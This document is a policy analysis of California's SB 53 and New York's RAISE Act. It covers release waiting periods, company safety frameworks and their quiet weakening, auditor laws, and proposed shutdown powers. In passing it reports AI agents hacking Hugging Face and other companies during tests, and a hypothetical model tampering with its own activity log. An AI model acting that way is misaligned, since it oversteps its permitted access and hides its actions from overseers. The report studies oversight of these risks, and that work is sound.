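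Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, got a similar result for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people: a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is small because researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The two estimates agree partly because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence. Amodei had earlier argued for slowing down enough to gain an extra year or two, and on either estimate this wait would provide only a fraction of that.

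### Sacks's objection

David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. He argued that a large company with one family of models can afford the fixed costs of the plan's requirements, but that the requirements would not work for the many small custom models businesses are now building.

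Fixed costs do weigh more heavily on smaller developers. A $5 million safety assessment would cost BigLab 0.25% of a year's revenue, but it would cost Startup, the invented developer with $80 million in revenue, more than 6%. A wait before release could also hurt Startup more, because BigLab could keep selling its older models while Startup might have nothing else to sell.

It is less clear that Amodei's plan would impose those costs on small companies. Parekh describes it as applying only to companies at or near the frontier, which would leave out most of the custom models that worry Sacks. Amodei had already answered a similar charge in August. According to Fortune (2026), he said that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies while giving smaller competitors an advantage, and that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies that earn little revenue or spend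 little on training.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act already draw such a line at $500 million in revenue, so either state could impose a wait on BigLab without imposing one on Startup. That would answer much of Sacks's complaint. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially ones that people can download and customize until few safeguards remain. Startup would be exempt from the wait even if it was about to post a dangerous model that nobody could take back.

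## What have the published documents shown so far?

By late 2026, anyone could read how the largest AI developers say they manage catastrophic risk, and researchers had begun to grade and compare the documents. Readers can learn what a company has promised and sometimes spot a contradiction, but checking whether the company kept its promises is much harder. SB 53 gives California no general power to inspect developers.

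### Five companies' frameworks

Anthropic was the first major company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, catalogued the safety frameworks of twelve developers along with related documents, including these:

| Company | Framework | Published |
|---|---|---|
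| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | December 19, 2025; latest version July 24, 2026 |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | December 30, 2025; replaced June 30, 2026 |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | April 7, 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | April 17, 2026 |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | May 28, 2026 |

All five companies had published some kind of safety policy before SB 53 took effect, so the law's main contribution is to make a large developer's framework binding.

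Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of best practice. OpenAI has a similar pair of documents. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the voluntary policy and dropped its promise to pause training whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. It now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one like it. SB 53's rule on justifying changes may not have applied to this rewrite, since Anthropic doesn't treat the policy as its legal framework.

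Anthropic explained the change at length anyway. But Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company can alter the policy at any time, so "the central principle is trust".

### Two ways to write a threshold

OpenAI and xAI both want to stop their models from helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon, but they wrote very different rules. The table compares OpenAI's framework with the December version of xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025).

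| | OpenAI, May 2026 | xAI, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The model gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat (Tier 2 of 3) | The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions |
| Safeguard | "Appropriate" measures, with no deployment while the remaining risk is unacceptable | Training the model to refuse, with filters on questions and answers |
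| Who decides | The Safety Advisory Group and outside experts make recommendations, and the older Preparedness Framework has more detail on approval | "Risk owners" are responsible for reducing the risks assigned to them |

*Counterfactual* assistance means help beyond what the novice could have got from the tools available in 2021. OpenAI's threshold describes the danger itself, which most readers would want to know about. But OpenAI uses a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence to decide whether a model has reached the threshold, so an outsider would struggle to show that the company was wrong.

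xAI's threshold measures how well its safeguards work, and it is a number, so a model either passes or fails. However, the test is an internal one that xAI developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and outsiders can't repeat it without the questions.

The threshold is also fairly lax, since a model that answers 4 of every 100 restricted questions passes. If every attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, someone who tried 50 times would have an 87% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts aren't independent, but persistent attackers do rephrase their questions.

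xAI's other numerical condition was weaker still. It used MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure, and required a dishonesty rate below one in two. A model that lied 49% of the time would have passed. In June 2026, according to Zhu, xAI replaced this condition with a general promise to determine whether each risk is acceptable. The old rule asked little of the model, but at least xAI could have failed it.

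According to the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, an internal governance body at Google DeepMind must approve a documented safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe enough) before broad deployment. The newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the governance section as thin and the framework as still dependent on internal judgment. It also describes a real improvement in the new version, which raises the security standard for misuse risks to cover insider threats and well-resourced non-state actors.

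The Midas Project complained that OpenAI left risk tiers out of its reports on three models. The complaint looks weak for harmful manipulation, because OpenAI never defined tiers for that category and promised to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". But OpenAI did define three tiers for loss of control, and it promised to review the tiers in each category before accepting a risk, so the missing assessment of loss of control is hard to explain.

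### Reports on new models

Companies have disclosed some uncomfortable results in the reports they publish with new models. For example, Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro includes a finding about the company's alert threshold for cyber abilities. ConductAtlas classifies this disclosure as high in severity. A hospital could use that information when deciding how quickly to patch its software.

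Readers may also need these reports to understand the frameworks, because the reports can include explanations that the frameworks leave out. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, contained its disputed explanation of when its misalignment safeguards applied. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 clarifies a threshold in version 3.3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, according to ConductAtlas (2026).

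Readers can't always tell which document is the one the law requires. OpenAI calls its transparency report under SB 53 a "Safety and Security Model Report" and says it also publishes details of its assessments in system cards, which SB 53 allows.

### How good are the frameworks?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from established risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%, so most could improve a great deal by adopting practices other companies already use.

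Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Stelling and colleagues also objected to phrases such as "may consider", which make it hard to predict what a company will do or to check afterwards whether it kept its word. OpenAI's newer framework has the same problem in places, such as where it says the company "may solicit" advice from outside experts, which doesn't commit it to seeking any.

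These grades describe the frameworks as they stood before SB 53 took effect, so they are a useful baseline but can't measure the law's effect. A low grade also isn't evidence of a violation, because the criteria require much more than SB 53 does and measure whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the company carries it out.

The more recent *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter rules on AI, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It said the frameworks still had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. According to KQED, it also found that all of these companies except xAI had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development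 at certain danger points.

A company can lengthen its framework while weakening its commitments. Meta's changelog records that its response to a "high" risk rating changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Meta can now release a model whose risk would be high without safeguards, but only if strong evidence convinces it that the safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level.

### Changes that companies didn't point out

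Zhu studied how much a reader would learn about such changes from the companies themselves. The study compares twelve pairs of successive versions from seven developers, promise by promise, and covers 710 commitments in all. For each material change, Zhu checked whether the company's own changelog or announcement identified what had changed and in which direction. Companies had published some account of the revision in eight of the twelve pairs:

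| Kind of change | Number | Not clearly identified by the company |
|---|---|---|
| Promise weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | 187 | 70% |
| Promise strengthened | 54 | 52% |
| Promise added | 151 | 62% |
| All | 392 | 64% |

If a vague mention of the right topic is enough, companies failed to identify only 30% of the changes. The gap between weakened and strengthened promises also nearly disappears, with companies failing to identify 33% of the weakened ones and 30% of the strengthened ones. So companies seem to mention the general topic about as often when they weaken a promise as when they strengthen one, but are less clear about what they changed when they weaken it.

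Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the material changes to existing promises weakened, removed or moved them, which supports the Future of Life Institute's broader complaint. There is reason for caution, though, because Claude models helped with the first-pass coding and ran the reliability checks, and no second person coded the changes independently. Zhu wrote the rules and settled the disagreements.

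When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it argued that SB 53 would ensure that companies' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Zhu's figures show little sign of this so far. Companies didn't clearly identify 60% of the changes in the three revisions completed before the law took effect, and 67% in the five after it. Two of those five may fall outside the law, because one was to Anthropic's voluntary policy and the other was by Naver, a South Korean company. Without them, the share is 66% (85 of 129 changes).

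Eight revisions are too few to show whether the law had any effect. Companies may also be complying, because SB 53 requires them to justify a material modification but not to list every promise that changed. Zhu proposes requiring such a list, with the direction of each change.

Anthropic's compliance framework shows why a justification for a change may not be enough. Its changelog records that in June 2026 the company revised a threshold for chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". A reader can't tell from this whether Anthropic raised or lowered the threshold. Comparing the old and new versions would show which, but Zhu found that the company had removed the three earlier versions from the portal that hosts the framework.

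Companies can also replace a document without changing its version number. In March 2025, before SB 53 took its final form, Meta changed its framework to exclude models that merely match the frontier, but kept the version number 1.1. Zhu could show the change only because the Internet Archive had saved the earlier file.

Regulation may have weakened one promise. In 2025 Microsoft promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. The February 2026 version changed this to at least every twelve months, and the company's changelog attributes the adjustment to "regulatory obligations". SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice both require a review at least once a year. Microsoft could have kept its stricter schedule under either, but a legal minimum makes it easier for a company to justify doing only what is required.

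### xAI's missing explanation

xAI's June 2026 revision looks like a more serious problem. Zhu counted 44 material changes, of which 24 weakened, removed or moved a promise and 10 strengthened one. One of them was the removal of the numerical honesty condition. Zhu, writing in September, found no changelog, announcement or other explanation from xAI.

xAI had published the new framework, so the question is whether it also published the justification that SB 53 requires within 30 days of a material modification. It may have put one somewhere that Zhu didn't find. It could also argue that none of the changes was material in the statute's sense, since Zhu judged each promise separately while the statute refers to modifying the framework as a whole. That argument would be difficult for a company that had dropped a numerical condition for releasing its models.

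If neither explanation holds, xAI missed a simple deadline. This would be one of the few violations that anyone could detect without inside information.

### Can anyone tell whether companies comply?

At the August hearing on the Hugging Face breach, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. She was not accusing every company of breaking the law.

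Some duties are easy to check from outside, and others are almost impossible:

| Question | Can an outsider check? |
|---|---|
| Did the model use enough computing to be covered? | Usually not, because the developer doesn't have to publish the amount |
| Does the framework address all ten required topics? | Yes, by reading it, though people may disagree about vague passages |
| Does the report on a new model include the assessments the framework promised? | Often, by comparing the two documents |
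| Did the company change its framework? | Yes, if someone saved the old version |
| Did the company run its tests properly and report all the results? | Not without access to its records |

Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have each published a framework that they say is meant to comply with SB 53, so the first question matters less for them. The last question matters most for safety. Suppose BigLab, the fictional large developer, reports that its model failed to help testers with a biological weapon. A careful reader could notice if BigLab left out the test, but not if the testers gave up after ten minutes or used an older version of the model.

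California's officials start with much the same documents as the public. They also receive confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, but the developers write those too. The attorney general can investigate, but only after someone suspects a violation. Under the European code, by contrast, a company must give the EU's AI Office each framework update within five business days, so, as Zhu points out, the office already has what it needs to compare versions.

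According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic publishes a redacted version of its goals for improving safety and gives the full version to all its full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. It has sensible reasons for the redactions, including not helping attackers, but SB 53 doesn't entitle California officials to see the full version on request.

Outsiders can learn more when a company gives them access, but the company then sets the terms of the investigation. METR and Redwood Research found strong evidence about how OpenAI's agents behaved in the Hugging Face breach. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited their investigation to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May.

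When Mission Local asked about Newsom's veto of SB 1047, his spokesperson Tara Gallegos replied that he had signed SB 53, which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Newsom's 2025 announcement of the law had made a similar point, citing the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations. This is a fair answer to someone who thinks SB 53 is too narrow, but it doesn't address Bauer-Kahan's point, because the department can recommend better rules without finding out whether companies follow the current ones.

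### How much detail is enough?

In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues count the level of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. Another is how to triage incident information so that officials deal with the most important reports first.

The two choices are connected. If BigLab promises to investigate any model that tampers with its own activity log, officials who learn of such tampering know that it matters and what BigLab should have done about it. If BigLab promises only to respond "as appropriate", they have to work out both themselves. A useful test of whether a promise is detailed enough is whether a knowledgeable reader could describe in advance what would break it. By that test, xAI's old honesty threshold was detailed enough, though far too lenient, and OpenAI's promise that it "may solicit" advice isn't detailed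 at all.

Publishing more detail has drawbacks. A company that names its exact test questions helps people train models to pass them, and one that describes its filters closely helps attackers get around them. A company may also be stuck with a poor test after researchers develop a better one, unless it publishes a revision. These are reasons to withhold particular technical facts, but they don't justify leaving out who makes the final decision to release a model.

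Three people who worked on *Trust but Verify* have since joined organizations with a stake in these questions. Co-author Michael Chen now works at Cal OES, co-author Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who was on the advisory group, has joined OpenAI. The report discloses these moves and states that all three completed their work on it beforehand. Cuéllar also helped lead the expert group that first proposed the "trust, but verify" approach, so the report's favorable view of SB 53 is not fully independent, though its questions about implementation are still good.

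### Benefits so far

The clearest benefit is that critics can now make specific accusations. The Midas Project compared OpenAI's framework with its reports on new models and identified a missing assessment of loss of control. OpenAI had to defend its compliance in public. Before SB 53, the Midas Project could have accused OpenAI only of breaking a voluntary promise. The attorney general can now seek a penalty if a company violates the law.

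The new duties also seem to have led some companies to document more. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracked three areas of dangerous ability, while its framework for regulators covers four kinds of risk and describes three levels of loss of control. California's law isn't the only reason, because OpenAI also wrote the document for European rules. The Future of Life Institute likewise linked the fuller frameworks to deadlines in both the United States and Europe.

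Nobody can yet measure whether disclosure has made AI models safer. A company might have delayed a model or added a safeguard because it didn't want to publish a bad result, and outsiders would probably never hear about it. It might equally have released the model on schedule and written a careful summary. To tell which happened, researchers would need records of how companies made release decisions before and after the law took effect, and SB 53 doesn't require companies to publish them.

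Cal OES's yearly summaries won't necessarily help, because they have to cover only critical safety incidents.

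## How could the laws be extended to audits, shutdown powers or review?

Governor Newsom said SB 53 "does a little, not enough," in a remark that Americans for Responsible Innovation quoted in November 2025. A year later, his administration recommended adding outside verification, emergency shutdown orders and wider incident reporting. Nearly all of these changes would require new legislation, because California's agencies can change very little about SB 53 themselves. New York's AI office can change more about the RAISE Act, but it probably can't make a developer wait before releasing a model.

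### What agencies can change without a new law

California's Department of Technology can only advise the legislature. Each year it makes recommendations on the definitions of *frontier model*, *frontier developer* and *large frontier developer*. It must consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, and input from academics, industry and the open-source community, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

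The compute threshold may need to be revisited often. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends the law's narrow scope but warns that the efficiency of AI training often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 6×10^25 in a year and 1.25×10^25 in four years, so a developer could train an equally capable model without crossing the threshold. Lowering the threshold would cover such models, along with more older, weaker ones.

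The three definitions determine which companies have duties but don't cover which events they must report. The department doesn't have to review the term *critical safety incident*, so the legislature could adopt all of the department's yearly recommendations and the Hugging Face breach would still be just as hard to classify. SB 53 lets Cal OES write rules only to accept equivalent federal reporting, so it can't widen the term. Neither agency can create a waiting period.

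New York's DFS office has more freedom because it can add reporting and publication duties by regulation. For example, it could require large developers to send it their frameworks or attach activity logs to their incident reports. It could probably also define *substantially modified*, which would clarify when an updated model needs a new transparency report. But a regulation can't ordinarily override the act's provisions, such as the $500 million revenue threshold.

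The office might try to create a short waiting period by requiring ten days' notice before each release and calling this an additional reporting duty. A developer would reply that the act lets it publish its report at the moment of release, and that the legislature dropped a deployment ban from the same law. New York's courts also restrain agencies that make major policy choices without the legislature. In 2014 the state's highest court struck down New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks because the city's health board had made a policy decision that belonged to legislators. Even if a notice rule survived, the office would only learn about the model earlier, because the act gives it no power to object.

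Under the present laws, the surest way to get a binding waiting period before release is for a developer to promise one. If BigLab, the invented large developer, promised in its framework to publish every report 30 days before release, either state could seek a penalty for a breach. In September 2026, Wiener, Bores and Illinois legislator Daniel Didech called for an industry safety pact, which companies could make enforceable by writing its terms into their frameworks. Each company could still drop its promise later if it published the new framework with a justification.

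### Two new laws on AI auditors

Newsom approved SB 813 on September 9, 2026 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), and AB 1405 became law the same day (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Both laws concern the people who check AI systems, but neither requires frontier developers to hire them.

SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a system for recognizing *independent verification organizations* (IVOs), outside bodies with the expertise to assess AI models for safety risks. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, under the state's Government Operations Agency, which will set requirements for IVOs. An IVO can recommend ways to address the risks it finds, but the California Senate describes the framework as voluntary, and developers can decline to hire an IVO.

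AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of auditors who assess whether AI systems comply with state law. It also sets standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. An earlier version would have let the public report misconduct by an auditor, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). The agency expected that version to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, more than the state expected to spend administering SB 53.

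Checking compliance and assessing safety can produce very different results. If BigLab promises that two outside groups will test each model for help with biological weapons, an auditor checking compliance needs to confirm that two groups did. An organization assessing safety should also ask whether the tests were any good. According to the California Assembly's analysis, an earlier draft of SB 813 defined a covered audit as either a check against state law or an assessment under an "advanced safety standard". The draft also provided for a state commission on AI standards and safety.

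A voluntary system will probably attract the companies that need it least. BigLab might hire an IVO to reassure banks and hospitals that its model is safe, but if it suspected that its safeguards were poor, it would have little reason to pay someone to confirm this.

### The executive order and the November recommendations

Governor Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on September 18, nine days after he approved the two auditing laws. He cited individuals' apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products, and AI agents that had hacked other companies, sometimes without being detected for months. The order gives the Government Operations Agency until May 1, 2027, to post its criteria for IVOs, and until December 1, 2027, to complete its initial work on auditors.

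The order required the agency to recommend possible changes to state law by November 16, after consulting Cal OES and national experts, but added no duties for developers. The recommendations had to address at least four ideas, including a "kill switch" to shut down a frontier model. SB 1047 would have required developers to have one, and Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, pointed out that Newsom was reviving parts of that bill after vetoing it.

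A few days later, Newsom named four outside advisers: the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich, and the former technology executive Jason Goldman (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026).

The Governor of California published the recommendations on November 18. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) gives further details, and Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, summarized others in reactions that the governor's office collected.

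| Idea in the September order | Recommendation in November | SB 53 now |
|---|---|---|
| Place verifiers inside large developers | Make embedded evaluators mandatory | No such duty |
| Have outsiders verify frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments | Require outside testing and verification, with baseline standards set by the state | Developers only disclose how far they involved outsiders |
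| Require a kill switch | Make developers show that they can shut models down, and let the state order a shutdown in an emergency | Neither |
| Count more losses of control as critical safety incidents | Widen reporting and require it within 48 hours | Narrow definition, with a 15-day deadline |

Under the idea in the September executive order, verifiers would have used standards that an IVO considered adequate. The November recommendations would instead have the state set minimum standards, so BigLab could no longer pass by following a framework in which it had promised very little.

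The recommendations also went beyond the order's four ideas and would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, which Amodei's proposed wait is also meant to slow. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who called the report excellent, joked that he hadn't expected to find a ban on this on page six, but the governor's summary describes a power to set limits, which could be much milder.

Almost all the reactions that the governor's office collected are enthusiastic, but they are weak evidence of wider support because the office chose them. The most consequential came from Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who promised to work with the legislature from January on standards, verification, incident reporting and "real shutdown authority".

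California legislators can introduce bills from December 7, 2026. Most California laws take effect on January 1 of the year after the governor signs them, so an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect on January 1, 2028, the same day Illinois's mandatory audits begin. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers instead of waiting.

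### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

OpenAI opposed SB 53 in 2025 but asked California to strengthen it in August 2026, weeks after disclosing that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The breach may have changed the company's position, but Bonta's investigation also gave it a reason to look cooperative.

People often suspect that established companies support strict rules because smaller rivals can't afford to comply. Sacks made a similar accusation about Amodei's plan. Embedded evaluators would add another fixed cost, which would be harder for small companies to bear.

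Whether Startup, the invented smaller developer, would have to pay depends on which companies the legislature covers. SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold would exempt it. But the November recommendations include baseline standards for "all AI companies". AVERI also welcomed a proposal to treat any company that invests heavily in AI research as a large frontier developer, regardless of revenue. That proposal would close a gap, because a lab can raise billions of dollars and train a dangerous model before it earns much. It would also add costs for the well-funded newcomers most likely to challenge OpenAI.

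The legislature could reduce this problem by charging developers in proportion to their revenue, or by having the state pay for smaller companies' evaluations. OpenAI's motives are a good reason to check how much a stronger rule would cost the company's competitors, but they don't show whether the rule is worth having.

### What each extension would need

The main options range from broader disclosure to a wait before release:

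| Option | Change in the law | Staff | Standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider incident reporting | A broader definition of a critical safety incident | Analysts who can sort reports by urgency | Triggers that a developer can recognize quickly |
| Outside verification | A duty to hire verifiers and give them access | Officials to license and supervise the verifiers | A minimum level of safety, or at least a method for checking frameworks |
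| Power to stop a model | Authority to issue orders, with a way to challenge them | Technical experts on call | A definition of an emergency |
| Review period | A fixed wait after notice to the state | Reviewers who can finish within that time | Grounds for an objection, if the state can block a release |

### Wider incident reporting

California could extend reporting without giving officials power over any model. It would mainly need to replace a definition that arguably did not cover the Hugging Face breach.

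A 48-hour deadline could still allow late reports unless California also adopted New York's reasonable-belief trigger. In the earlier example of the falsified activity log, BigLab's team reasonably believed on March 3 that an incident had occurred, but its managers did not conclude this until March 10. Under California's present trigger, "discovering" the incident, a court could decide that BigLab discovered it on March 10, in which case the 48-hour deadline would not expire until March 12.

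A wider definition could also produce many more reports. If five companies each reported as many losses of control as Bonta alleges at OpenAI, Cal OES would receive more than 400 reports, and its staff would have to pick out the few that needed an immediate response. Bullock liked the proposals on incident reporting but cautioned that a lot depends on a bill's detailed wording.

Two other recommendations would give the state more information at little cost to its budget. One would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, whom SB 53 leaves out. The other would make developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. The state could then notice rapid growth in AI's role in building new models, even if the developer never released any of them.

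### Outside verification

California considered requiring yearly audits in SB 53 but dropped them, while Illinois has since made them mandatory. If California did require audits, verifiers recognized under SB 813 could carry them out, but the state has not yet recognized any. The criteria for recognition may not appear until May 2027, and applicants would then need time to qualify.

Embedded evaluators could see much more than auditors who visit once a year. In the earlier example of a Tuesday release, BigLab's staff began using a model in April and customers got it in June. An embedded evaluator could examine the model in April, watch how staff used it and ask why a test had failed. But evaluators who work beside BigLab's employees all year may become reluctant to criticize them.

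Auditors' reliance on AI companies for business creates a similar problem. Rif Saurous of METR, which evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that they keep getting work. Under the November recommendations, according to Lost Coast Outpost, the state would license verifiers, could revoke the license of one that lost its independence, and would consider assigning evaluations itself instead of letting developers choose their verifiers.

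If BigLab can't choose its verifier, it can't reward a lenient one with next year's contract. The state would still need to match verifiers to the work, because a group good at testing cyberattacks may know little about biological viruses. Bullock noted that the report left the legislature to decide who selects the verifiers and who pays them.

The panel also suggested a surcharge on verifiers' fees to fund CalCompute, the state's planned public computing cluster. If five developers each paid $5 million a year for verification, a 10% surcharge would raise $2.5 million. At $2.50 per chip-hour, that would rent about 114 chips for a year. That many chips would be useful to a university laboratory but is a tiny number for a frontier developer.

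The hardest choice may be deciding what happens after a bad result. The legislature could require BigLab to publish the verifier's conclusion, which would be another form of disclosure. It could have the verifier notify the attorney general, who might seek a penalty. Or it could prohibit BigLab from releasing a model until it passes, which would turn verification into approval by a licensed private body. Singer and colleagues expect many governments to want confidence that a model has had suitable safety tests before allowing its deployment.

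### Power to stop a model

A shutdown power would differ from SB 53's penalties because it could limit harm while an incident was still happening. According to Lost Coast Outpost, California's would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. It would work roughly like this:

1. Before any emergency, the developer prepares a procedure for containing its model, and an independent verifier checks that it works.
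2. The developer or the state learns that the model is causing serious danger.
3. The developer gets the chance to contain it.
4. If the developer refuses, the state orders an immediate shutdown.

This would be faster than most lawsuits. Bonta sued OpenAI almost four months after the company disclosed the Hugging Face breach, although a court can act sooner when the state asks for an emergency order.

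Shutdown powers are useful only if someone knows which model to stop. Hugging Face had ended the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's own test, so a state official with full shutdown powers would not have known which company to give the order to. The powers would depend on better monitoring by developers and faster reports to the state. They also wouldn't work on copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

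Shutting down a model can cause harm too. If a hospital used BigLab's model to schedule operations, a sudden shutdown might endanger patients who had nothing to do with the emergency. The legislature might let the state order something narrower, such as cutting an agent's internet access while leaving ordinary customers connected. The legislature would also have to decide how long an order could last and how quickly BigLab could challenge it in court. Speed would matter to BigLab because each hour of a shutdown would cost it about $228,000 in revenue, if all of the company's $2 billion a year came from the model.

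The proposed cap on recursive self-improvement, like Amodei's wait, would need inspectors with access to a company's internal records. AVERI wants verifiers to make monitoring for recursive self-improvement their first priority. Without that monitoring, the state could not tell whether a company had exceeded the cap.

### A review period

The main proposals in the governor's summary don't include a fixed review period before release, but mandatory testing could still delay a release. If BigLab finished a model on March 1, 2028, and its verifiers needed three weeks to test it before deployment, BigLab couldn't lawfully release it until March 22. The length of the delay would depend on the tests, and no state official would have to approve the result unless the legislature added that step.

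A legislature that wanted only a fixed waiting period could replace "before, or concurrently with" in either law with "at least 30 days before". The state would need hardly any new staff.

Giving an official the power to object would take much more. The bill would have to specify how a developer notifies the state, when the clock starts, what evidence the developer must provide and whether it can appeal. It would also have to set out what happens if the office misses its deadline. If the developer can then go ahead, an understaffed office will let models through by default, but if the developer must wait, the staff shortage could delay a safe model for months.

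The November recommendations could make a review period easier to add later if they lead to a safety standard that officials can base an objection on. Neither state has one now. Suppose California required safeguards to stop at least 99% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon, and BigLab's safeguards stopped only half. Officials could object by citing the test result, without having to decide for themselves how much risk was reasonable. Someone would still have to choose the 99% threshold and decide which attempts to include in the test.
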